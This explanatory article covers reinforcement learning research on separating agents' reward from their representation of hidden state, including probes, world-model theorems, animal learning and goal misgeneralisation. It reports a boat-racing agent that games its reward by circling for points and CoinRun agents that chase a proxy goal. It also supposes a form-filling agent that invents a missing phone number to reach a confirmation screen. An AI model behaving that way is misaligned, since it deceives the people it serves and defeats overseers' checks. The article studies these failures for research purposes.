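# Separating reward from hidden state in reinforcement learning experiments

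## Why can a high score not show what an agent has learned?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which returns a number, the reward, that measures how well things are going. Unlike a program in supervised learning, which learns from examples labelled with the right answers, the agent has to find out which actions bring reward by trying them. The reward for a good action may arrive many steps later.

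An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. In practice, many algorithms shrink later rewards a little so that quick success counts for more. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, calculates that with a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1.0 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86.

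At each step, the agent receives an observation, which seldom includes everything that matters and may be noisy. In the overview's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, so the same view of a door could come from many places, each requiring a different move. The hidden state is the part of the environment's true condition that the agent never observes. The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and it often contains clues that the latest observation lacks.

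Anyone who knows how the environment works can turn a history into a belief state, which is a list of probabilities, one for each possible hidden state, given everything observed so far. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte et al., 2021) gives the rule for updating the belief, which uses only the previous belief, the action and the new observation. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in either of two corridors, and a red door comes into view 80% of the time in the first and 20% of the time in the second. If the agent sees a red door, its belief moves from 50–50 to 80–20. An agent that acts on the belief state can do as well as one that remembers its whole history, though computing the belief exactly is infeasible in most large problems. In some tasks the history settles the hidden state completely, so the agent only has to work out the state and remember it.

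### One score, several strategies

For example, an agent might fill in a five-page online application form. The site saves a page only if every entry on it passes a check. When a page fails, the site briefly shows a notice and lets the agent continue. The hidden state is the set of pages saved so far. The reward is 1 if the agent presses Submit with all five saved, and 0 otherwise.

On a five-page form, one policy keeps track of which pages have been saved and goes back to repair any that are missing. Another fills in pages one to five and presses Submit. If every page passes in 98 out of 100 training forms, the first policy succeeds every time and the second succeeds 98% of the time, a difference small enough to be hidden by training noise. On a site where 40% of forms have a page that fails, the second policy's success rate drops to 60%. The second policy is a shortcut, meaning a rule that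 earns reward in training without tracking the state or goal the designer intended.

The reward, the hidden state and the surface cues are confounded because they vary together in training. A form that has reached page five nearly always has five saved pages and nearly always earns the reward. A policy affects its expected return only through the actions it takes on the histories that come up, so two networks that act alike on those histories have the same expected return, whatever they compute internally. More training on the same forms can separate networks that have learned different things only through the 2% of cases where they act differently.

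The problem also arises in experiments with animals. *Uncovering the 'state'* (Langdon, Song and Niv, 2019), a review of how animals and people represent tasks, describes an experiment with a light and a lever. An animal earns a reward by pressing the lever after a green light or leaving it alone after a red one. The light has gone by the time the lever appears, so its colour is part of the hidden state. An animal that ignores the colour can still repeat whatever worked last time and switch after a failure, and this rule fits the sequence of trials illustrated in the review. The rule always produces the action that would have been right on the previous trial, so its success rate equals the chance that the colour repeats. If nine trials in ten have the same colour as the one before, the animal earns 90% of the rewards without remembering the colours.

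Tracking the state is only one of the things people mean when they ask whether an agent has "understood" its task. An agent represents the current state if something inside it carries that information, such as which pages the site has saved. A world model requires more, namely information from which one could predict the environment's next states, such as the fact that changing the answer on page two will wipe page four. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use the term more broadly. They count a suitable representation of the current state as a world model, and deliberately do not require the ability to simulate what actions would do. They also point out that accuracy does not prove that a system has either a state representation or a world model. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table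 of move sequences, and it would be unhelpful to credit it with a model of the game.

Even an agent that tracks the saved pages perfectly might aim for the confirmation screen instead of an accurate application. As long as the applicant's details are complete, both goals lead to the same keystrokes. If a phone number is missing, an agent aiming for accuracy stops and asks for it, while an agent aiming for the confirmation screen makes one up. The confirmation screen is a proxy goal, and researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. Testing whether an agent represents the saved pages would not catch this failure, because both agents would pass.

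Sometimes a high score is misleading because the reward is faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat-racing agent that Amodei and Clark trained in 2016. It scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. That agent did what it was rewarded for. In the form example the reward is sound, but a high return still doesn't show what the agent has learned.

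### Two ways to pull reward and state apart

Experimenters can change the environment so that reward no longer coincides with its usual cues, and then watch what the agent does. For example, they might make pages fail more often or move the Submit button. This method needs no access to the agent's internals, and it measures behaviour in new conditions, which is what a user cares about. Its weakness is that a failure can have more than one explanation. An agent that submits an incomplete form may have lost track of the pages, or it may have tracked them but never learned to go back.

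The alternative is to leave the environment alone and take two measurements on the same agent, one of its reward and one of the information about the hidden state inside it. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, does this with small artificial machines whose true state the experimenter knows at every step. The method separates the two explanations, but it requires that knowledge of the true state as well as access to the network, and outside the laboratory people often have neither. (The phrase "decoupled reinforcement learning" also names an unrelated idea, from Everitt and colleagues, in which an agent can learn the reward of a state without being in it.)

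### Reading the state out of a network

A network that receives only the latest observation cannot keep track of the saved pages, because the notice has already vanished. A recurrent network can, because it carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next and combines it with each new observation to keep a running summary of the history. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this as more common in deep learning than maintaining an explicit belief. Allchin's main agent is a small recurrent network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with a vector of 128 numbers. Machine-learning papers often call that vector the network's "hidden state", but "activations" is safer because "hidden state" can be confused with the hidden state of the environment.

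Researchers use a linear probe to test whether the activations contain the state. They run the trained agent, record its activations and the true state at each step, and train a simple classifier to predict the state from the activations. They then test the classifier on new episodes. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one might compute the state itself, and its success would then reveal little about the agent.

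A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If a form spends 40% of its time in its most common state, always guessing that state is right 40% of the time. A probe with 85% accuracy then has a probe gap of 0.45, the margin over guessing. The largest possible gap is 0.60, so the probe recovery is 0.45 divided by 0.60, or 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing, and 1 means it identifies the state every time. Even a recovery of 1 does not show that the agent uses the state.

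A low probe reading may mean that the network could not have held the state at all. Allchin checks this by training the same architecture directly on the correct answers to measure its supervised capacity. If that training succeeds and the reward-trained agent's probe still falls short, the network could have held the state, but training on reward did not teach it to.

### How the agents learn

The agents in these experiments mostly learn by policy-gradient training. The agent plays some episodes, and the algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that preceded a high return more likely and the others less so. In its simplest form the adjustment follows the average of

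R × Σ ∇ log π(action | history),

where R is the return, π is the probability the policy gives to the action it took, ∇ is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise that probability, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. The hidden state appears nowhere in the formula. When the only reward comes at the end, a single number has to grade every action in the episode, so a form that fails because of one bad entry counts against the good entries too.

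Advantage actor-critic (A2C) reduces this noise by adding a second output, the critic, which estimates the return from the current position. The algorithm scores each action by subtracting this estimate from the actual return. If the estimate is 0.7, the action gets +0.3 when the agent succeeds and −0.7 when it fails. Allchin's study uses A2C as its deliberately weak learner.

The stronger learner is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It makes several passes over each batch of experience, which lets it learn more from the same episodes but risks changing the policy too much on limited evidence. PPO limits that risk by clipping the objective. Once an action's probability has moved a set proportion from its old value, moving it further in the same direction brings no further gain. Allchin sets the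 proportion at 0.2, so if an action had a probability of 0.30 when the agent collected the batch, raising it beyond 0.36 brings no further gain. His version of PPO also smooths the critic's grades over many steps and rescales them, so clipping is only one of the improvements that make it the stronger learner.

### The four combinations

With reward and state measured separately, every agent falls into one of four groups, depending on whether its reward is high and whether it represents the state. A success rate of 60% may be poor on one task and the best possible on another, so Allchin divides the agent's success rate by the best rate that any policy could reach. He counts this oracle-normalised reward as high if it is at least 0.85, and treats the state as represented if the average probe recovery is at least 0.5. The table shows what each combination would mean, with his counts for 153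 randomly generated machines. He trained five PPO agents on each machine.

| | State represented | State not represented |
|---|---|---|
| **High reward** | The agent does well and the state is there to be read. In the form example, it repairs missing pages. **26 machines** | The agent probably relies on a shortcut, or the task never needed the full state. It submits after page five, and that usually works. **2 machines** |
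| **Low reward** | A planning gap: the information is present but the agent acts badly. The activations show that page three is missing, and the agent submits anyway. **21 machines** | The agent has learned neither the task nor its state. **104 machines** |

Allchin calls both right-hand cells a perception gap, because the supervised check showed that the network could have represented the state. The term therefore covers both agents that succeed by a shortcut and a much larger number that fail.

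In the top row, 26 of the 28 machines with high reward also had a readable state, so in this collection a high score was rather good evidence that the agent had learned the state. But Allchin had excluded every machine on which random play came close to the best possible result. In the remaining tasks, the agent controlled only about half the moves and had to correct for the rest, so shortcuts had little chance of earning a high reward. He also chose the mixture of machines deliberately, so the counts are not estimates of how often each outcome occurs in general. The division between the two left-hand cells also depends on the cutoff for high reward. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of solved machines, from 32 to 16.

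Low scores are ambiguous too. Of the 125 machines with low reward, 21 had agents whose activations contained the state. Someone who saw only the scores would have grouped these 21 with the other 104, and might have tried to teach their agents something they already represented.

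## When does success require a model of the world?

Allchin's counts describe one collection of small machines. A theorem could give a more general answer by identifying a level of success that no agent can reach without a model of its world. In an early attempt, the good regulator theorem, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) concluded that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must be deterministic, meaning that it always chooses the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby count this rule for choosing actions as the model, even if it prescribes one action for every state, so a heater that is permanently on could qualify.

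Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. Such an agent receives a goal along with its observations and can act differently for different goals. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal chains several of these together, and its depth, n, is the number of simple goals in the chain. A goal can also include alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot succeeds by either repairing a machine step by step or finding an engineer.

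The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy. It must also be reasonably competent, achieving every goal of depth up to n at least 1 − d times as often as the best policy for that goal, where d is its failure rate. With d = 0.2, that means at least 80% as often. For a single goal, 1 − d corresponds to Allchin's oracle-normalised reward, but the theorem requires a minimum level across a whole family of goals.

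Richens and colleagues define a world model as estimates of the transition probabilities, where each probability, P, is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They show that anyone who can give the agent goals can work out these probabilities from its choices.

### Questioning a policy

Suppose the online form now displays a list of saved pages, so that nothing is hidden, and lets the user clear a page and save it again. Pressing Save on page three works 70% of the time. To find out whether the agent's policy contains that number, a questioner sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can press the left arrow key and then get at most six successes from ten attempts to save page three, or press the right arrow key and then get more than six. The agent can't influence whether a save succeeds, so it should choose the likelier alternative. The chance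 of more than six successes is 65%, so it should press the right arrow. If the questioner raises the threshold to seven, the chance of at most seven successes is 62%, and the agent should switch to the left arrow. A switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7. The questioner needs to see only the agent's first key press for each goal.

A less competent agent gives a blurrier answer. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely as the better one, so it could switch anywhere from six to eight. In general, the error is at most

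√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

Each attempt adds two links to the goal, one for pressing Save on page three and one for getting the required result. The first key press adds one more, so 25 attempts give a depth of 51. If P = 0.5 and d = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50), or 0.10. With 100 attempts, the depth is 201 and the bound falls to 0.05. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts, as it does when estimating a coin's bias from tosses.

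Longer goals can compensate for a high failure rate. With d = 0.9, the bound is still 0.10 at n = 501, though the agent would have to reach a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals 501 links long. The bound is less informative for rare transitions. For a transition with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 201 is about 0.01 even for a perfect agent, as large as the probability itself. A competent agent may therefore never have learned that the transition can happen.

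Exact transition probabilities give the chance that a page passes with each possible entry, but in general they do not determine whether a page that failed would have passed on that occasion with a different entry. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows this with a small counterexample.

If every goal calls for a result immediately after the first action, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce that result, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove in their second theorem that even perfect performance on all such goals doesn't let an observer narrow down the transition probabilities. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot rule out any value between 0 and 1 for a transition probability.

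The test of the questioning method used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in each state. The agents built an explicit model from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random play and then planned with it. The questioner saw only the agents' choices. Its estimated probabilities were off by 0.171 on average for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, and by 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 600. Most of that improvement came from the agents' experience. Deeper goals alone reduced the error for the 500-step agents only to 0.155, presumably because the questions could not reveal knowledge those agents lacked.

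Every agent failed completely on some goals, which made the theorem's bound uninformative for these agents, but the method still worked. This is encouraging for using the method on imperfect agents. However, these agents contained a model by design and never received a reward. The experiment therefore shows that questioning an agent can recover a model it already has, but leaves open whether training on reward would create one.

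### Random policies and hidden states

The theorem does not cover agents like Allchin's, which sample their actions from learned probabilities and never see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both cases.

Randomness makes the policy harder to interpret. An agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives picks the better one half the time, so it always reaches at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices give no information about which alternative is better. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. His bound is also looser than the original. For P = 0.5 and 100 attempts, it is about 0.07 for a perfect agent and about 0.12 at d = 0.4, compared with 0.05 and 0.06 in the original. He also shows that far simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents,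 such as a choice between two successes in a row and one failure.

His result for partial observation is surprising. Even if the site shows the same blank screen whatever the agent does, an agent that can do well on goals about which pages are really saved must have a policy that contains the transition probabilities. This is because the goals are either-or, and the agent needs to know those probabilities only to choose its first key press. After that, it can press keys at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually make the required attempts without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

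The result changes if the goals concern what the agent observes. If the screen is blank in every state, the transition probabilities do not affect what the agent sees, so the best policies do not depend on them, and nobody can recover them from even a perfect agent's policy. How much an observer can recover in less extreme cases is an open problem. The theorem also does not explain how an agent with a blank screen would learn the probabilities. It shows what such an agent must contain if it succeeds, but training might never produce one.

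Nayebi avoids the difficulty by using bets about future observations, and obtains a result about memory. Suppose two histories end on the same screen, but pressing Submit brings up the confirmation page 90% of the time after one history and 10% of the time after the other. The agent has to bet on whether the page will appear. If its memory is identical in the two cases, it must bet the same way in both, so on average it wins half its bets. An agent that remembered the difference would win 90%. Relative to that agent, the forgetful agent's failure rate is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44.

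In Nayebi's general version, the average failure rate is at least

q × 2g / (1 + 2g),

where g is how far the two probabilities lie from 50% (here 0.4) and q is how often the agent faces a bet that turns on a distinction it has forgotten. If q is 1, the formula gives the same 0.44. If only one bet in ten turns on the distinction, the minimum falls to 0.044, a loss that would be easy to miss. Success forces an agent to remember a difference only to the extent that forgetting it costs something.

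An agent's bets may not reveal its exact beliefs, even if it bets perfectly. An agent that thinks page three is probably saved makes the same bet whether it puts the chance at 60% or 90%. To estimate that probability, the questioner has to let the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi's upper bound on the typical error is 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average failure rate of 1%.

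### What a single reward can leave out

An agent can also plan well with a model that gets the world wrong. Many planning methods keep an estimate v of each state's value, the return the agent can expect from there. They improve the estimate by repeatedly replacing the value of a state s with

E[ r + γ v(s′) ],

the expected immediate reward r plus the value of the next state s′, shrunk by the discount factor γ. This step is a Bellman update. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they give the same updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will do equally well with either model.

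Suppose that pressing Save leads to "accepted", worth 1, or "rejected", worth 0, with equal probability. A model in which Save always leads to "pending", worth 0.5, is always wrong about the outcome, but it produces the same average and therefore the same update. Now add a second goal, for which "accepted" is worth 1 and the other two outcomes are worth 0. The true average is still 0.5, but the model's average is 0, so the model no longer produces the correct update for both goals.

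Grimm and colleagues calculate how quickly extra requirements eliminate alternatives to the true model. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition probabilities have 1,900 degrees of freedom. Requiring correct updates for 5 suitably different policies and 10 independent value functions leaves at most 1,000. With 20 independent value functions, none are left, so only the true model meets the requirements.

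They argue that a designer with limited computing power should use this freedom. A model fitted to predict the next state as accurately as possible may use its capacity on details that do not affect decisions, a weakness that *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also attributes to classical methods. Fitting a model this way can even miss a simpler one that would have given exactly the right updates. But the true model is always among the acceptable ones. Value equivalence shows what an agent can leave out of its model, but an agent that has learned more than it needs can keep the extra detail without loss.

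An agent's memory of its history is sufficient if it keeps every distinction the agent needs to act well, and minimal if it keeps no others. Nayebi proves that if two agents with minimal memories approach perfect performance on the same bets, they must sort histories into the same groups, though they may label the groups differently. The proof assumes minimality, which good performance does not guarantee.

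In online debates about networks that play the board game Othello, some people have argued that a stronger player may hold less information about the board than a weaker one, because training on reward gradually removes information that does not affect its moves. Their extreme example is a chess endgame database, which plays perfectly by looking up the position and does not retain whatever model its makers used to compute the moves. The database needs the current state to find the right entry, but it need not contain any information about which position comes next. Others reply that large networks seldom train for long enough to lose this information and have ample capacity to keep it. How often training discards a world model is an empirical question.

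### One goal and many

This is consistent with the result of Richens and colleagues, whose agents must succeed at a large family of goals. Each new goal makes different outcomes valuable, which rules out more of the faulty models that were good enough for the earlier goals. With enough goals, both arguments lead to the true transition probabilities.

An agent that fills in forms for a single reward has to know which pages are missing, but not that Save works 70% of the time on page three. If a save fails, the agent should try again whether the chance of success is 30% or 90%, so knowing the probability does not increase its return. Knowing it helps only with the either-or goals.

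Between these extremes, an agent that is competent at a limited range of tasks must have a correspondingly limited model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves this for actions that reliably achieve what the agent intends, such as picking up a block within a robot's reach. The result does not extend to other actions, such as grasping at a block across the room. A narrow model can also be more useful. The paper tested a planner that used a language model to predict the results of actions in simulated tasks with five blocks. Over four runs, the planner earned an average reward of 1.56 when it considered only suitable actions and 0.79 when it considered all of them.

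Most experiments that compare reward with knowledge of the hidden state train each agent on one task, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them. An oracle-normalised reward of 0.95 means a failure rate of 0.05 on one goal, and does not measure performance on the thousands of other goals the agent might have faced. The questioning method cannot be used either, because an agent trained this way usually has no input for a new goal. Allchin explores a related idea by varying how many independent things a network has to predict.

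A single task can still force an agent to track part of the hidden state. If two states require different actions, and confusing them would often lose a lot of reward, no agent can score well without telling them apart. But an agent can merge states that require the same action without losing any reward. This could explain some perception gaps in high-scoring agents, so an experimenter has to know which distinctions the reward depends on before treating a low probe reading as a failure to learn.

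Finding a model in a policy does not show that the agent plans with it, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. If a policy were just a table listing the correct first key press for every either-or goal, a questioner could still recover the transition probabilities from it to high accuracy, even though using the table involves no simulation. Conversely, an agent may have an accurate model but plan so badly that its choices conceal it. Questioning the policy could miss that model, while a probe of the activations might find it, as a probe found the current state in Allchin's planning-gap machines.

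## What does behaviour reveal when the reward is withheld or moved?

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether rats could learn a maze without reward. Hungry rats ran the maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time, and another never did. A third group found food only from day 11 onward.

Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on data from Tolman's maze experiment, shows errors falling steadily in the rats that always found food and staying high in those that never did. In the group that first found food on day 11, errors fell sharply on day 12. Another textbook figure, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, shows that from then on these rats did as well as those that had found food every day. Tolman concluded that they had learned the layout during the ten unrewarded days, when their errors gave little sign of it, but had no reason to use it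 until food appeared. He called this latent learning.

The speed of the change is the main evidence, because Tolman and Honzik's rats had found food only once before day 12. In a maze with ten junctions, a simple learner that updates only the value of the junction it has just left would take much longer. The first piece of food would raise the value of the last junction, the next run would raise the value of the one before it, and the first junction's value would not rise until the tenth run. A learner that credits every turn on a successful run would be faster, but it would also credit the wrong turns.

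The unrewarded rats also improved a little over the first ten days, perhaps because leaving the maze was a weak reward in itself. A weak reward might explain a slow decline in errors, but it would be unlikely to explain a sudden one.

Latent learning need not involve a full world model. A rat could instead store a successor representation, which is a table M(s, s′) of how often it can expect to visit each place s′ after starting from s, with distant visits counting for less. It can fill in this table by wandering about without any reward. When food appears, it can calculate the value of every place at once:

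V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′),

where r(s′) is the reward at s′ and the sum runs over all places. The table depends on how the rat usually moved while exploring, and it does not list the result of each possible turn.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) uses this idea to model why the type of exploration matters. It describes an experiment in which Karn and Munn gave groups of rats different experience before introducing food. Some rats only got used to confinement. Others explored the maze for five days, with each trial ending when they reached the empty place where food would later appear. This earlier experience significantly affected how the rats learned once there was food. Latent learning experiments therefore show that animals learn something useful about a layout without reward, but the sudden improvement alone isn't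 enough to establish what form that knowledge takes.

### A habit that looks like planning

Psychologists have also tried to identify planning from the pattern of a subject's choices. In the two-step task, a person first chooses between two options, and each option can lead to either of two second-stage states. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) describes the standard version. Each first option leads to its usual state 70% of the time and to the other state 30% of the time. The person then makes another choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

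Suppose the first choice is between option A, which usually leads to one state, the blue room, and option B, which usually leads to another, the red room. Someone chooses A, lands in the red room by a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner, which repeats whatever was followed by reward, becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner with a model of the transitions becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to the red room. Researchers look for this difference in choices after rare transitions.

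Researchers can't tell from participants' winnings whether they planned or relied on model-free learning. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planning earns no more than model-free learning in this version of the task, even though the strategies are quite different.

The pattern of choices can mislead too. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a range of strategies and found conditions in which model-free ones "masquerade" as planning. Some apparently harmless changes to the task caused problems. They also point out that the task needs randomness so that different strategies produce different choices, but that too much makes working out the best strategy not worth the subject's effort.

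A habit can look like planning when the subject infers a hidden state. Suppose one room gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the good room occasionally changes. The subject never sees which room is good but can infer it from recent wins. For example, a win in the red room raises the probability that red is good from 50% to 80%. Suppose the subject also has two fixed habits, choosing A when blue is probably good and B when red is. After choosing A, landing in red and winning, it switches to B, just as a planner would.

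The subject has tracked a hidden state, but it has not predicted where A or B will lead. Its habits would work just as well without information about the transitions. The test for planning has instead detected a good representation of the current state combined with a lookup rule.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes this as a particular concern in animal experiments, where subjects train for a long time and the good option is much better than the bad one. People may develop similar habits. A distracting second task normally disrupts planning, but after extensive training, people's choices still look planned during the second task.

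To separate the two strategies, which the original task had confounded, the experimenters reversed the transitions from time to time. Once A leads mainly to red, the old habit of choosing B when red is good leads to the wrong choice. A planner has to revise only its estimate of where A and B lead, whereas a learner that relies on habits has to replace them.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of test to neural networks in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, but in testing they put it in a random place that the agent could reach.

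The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They still avoided obstacles and enemies, so they had kept their skills. They had learned to move right, a proxy goal that had earned the full reward on every training level. Langosco and colleagues presented these results as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation.

To measure goal misgeneralisation, the researchers separated runs where the agent reached the end of the level without the coin from runs where it died or got stuck, which they treated as capability failures. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

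They also proposed formally defining goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which the agent's path is more probable under some goal than under a simple rule with no goal. They tested this definition on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. Paths that headed efficiently for the goal's old location were more than 99.9% likely to be goal-directed, compared with about 7% for paths from a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually have to rely on scores and on watching the agent.

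The agents in CoinRun might have been heading for the wall rather than just moving right, because the coin had always been next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times that it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future return, gave its highest values just before the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The part that chose actions and the part that evaluated them had learned different proxies during the same training.

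In training, a mouse in a maze earned its reward by reaching a yellow line. When the test offered a yellow gem and a red line, the mouse went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour mattered more than shape in its choice, but the training reward was consistent with seeking yellow objects or seeking lines, so whether the choice was an error depends on what the designer wanted.

### Coins collected by accident

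An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by treating the coin as invisible. Even the agents that had only seen coins at the end missed visible coins less often than expected from this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a recurrent network. Their agent also ran past the coin, so the network's memory did not prevent the problem. The agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which means that nearly all of its success on levels with a displaced coin was accidental.

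An agent's raw score can be misleading without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random position, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%, so the standard agent's advantage was only 3.63 percentage points.

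That advantage is too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error of a rate measured over 50,000 levels is about 0.2 points. But it doesn't show that the agent was looking for the coin. A trained agent avoids monsters and pits better, so it survives longer and runs into more coins. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The invisible-coin test is a better control because it removes only the coin and leaves the agent's skills the same.

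Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary method, ACE. Their ACE agent used unrewarded images from 50 test levels to produce two candidate goals, and a person chose the right one. After further training towards that goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is 16.20 points above the baseline, more than four times the standard agent's margin, but unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent had also trained on the test levels.

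Shah and colleagues also varied where the coin appeared in training. An agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues put cheese at random within a region in the corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed to stop an agent from relying on a proxy therefore depends on the task.

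### Why rare exceptions are not enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains when ordinary training can leave a proxy goal in place. The paper divides levels by whether they distinguish the proxy from the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. For example, if the proxy is to reach the end of the level, a CoinRun level with the coin at the end is non-distinguishing, because an agent that reaches the end also gets the coin. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount.

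Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best possible return, and α is at most ε, it can stop at this agent. In a new environment where a fraction β of levels are distinguishing, the agent can fall short of the best return by more than βC.

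In the form example, an agent that always submits after page five loses only 0.02 in training, but 0.40 on the site where pages fail more often. The theorem shows that a training score within 0.02 of the best cannot rule out a proxy-seeking agent, but it does not imply that training will produce one.

The proposed remedy changes what training tries to achieve. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible expected return there and its own. Instead of maximising the average return over a fixed mixture of levels, minimax-regret training looks for a policy π that minimises the worst regret:

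minimise over π the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where Λ is any mixture of levels and G is the agent's average regret on it. One can think of an adversary that chooses the levels on which the agent has most to gain. If the agent submits incomplete forms, its regret on forms with a failed page is 1, so the adversary will choose only those forms until the agent learns to repair them.

If the agent can see everything relevant about its level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. This rules out following a proxy that causes a large loss on any level, however rare that level was at first.

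Training on the levels where the agent's return is lowest can fail because some levels are impossible, and even a perfect agent gets no return on them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this approach on a maze task, the adversary filled about 80% of its collection with unsolvable mazes in most runs, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. An impossible level has zero regret, so maximising regret does not favour it.

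Hidden states weaken the guarantee. Suppose two forms look identical, but one requires the left button and the other the right. An agent that cannot tell them apart does best in the worst case by choosing at random, which gives a regret of 0.5 on either form. Once its worst regret is 0.5, training gives the agent no incentive to reduce smaller regrets elsewhere, so it could lose up to 0.5 on forms that it could have completed perfectly. In general, the bound grows from ε to ε + g, where g is the difference between the smallest achievable worst-case regret and the regret that is unavoidable after training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement of minimax regret that could address this.

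The method also requires training the agent on the distinguishing levels with a correct reward. If the reward is wrong in the unusual cases that reveal the proxy, the adversary will find those cases, but training on them will teach the agent the wrong behaviour.

### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their theory in three grid worlds, each a 13 × 13 maze. In Keys and Chests, most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so an agent that went after every key wasted time. The table shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before ordinary training produced agents that pursued the true goal.

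| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, they did poorly on the true goal but well on the proxy, reaching the corner or the dish, or carrying more keys than they could use. This check matters because a low return alone could have meant that the unfamiliar levels were too hard.

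The thresholds depend partly on how the agent's input encodes the maze. In Cheese on a Dish, the input normally contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra copies of the dish's position made the dish a stronger cue and ordinary training more likely to fail, but had little effect on the minimax-regret methods.

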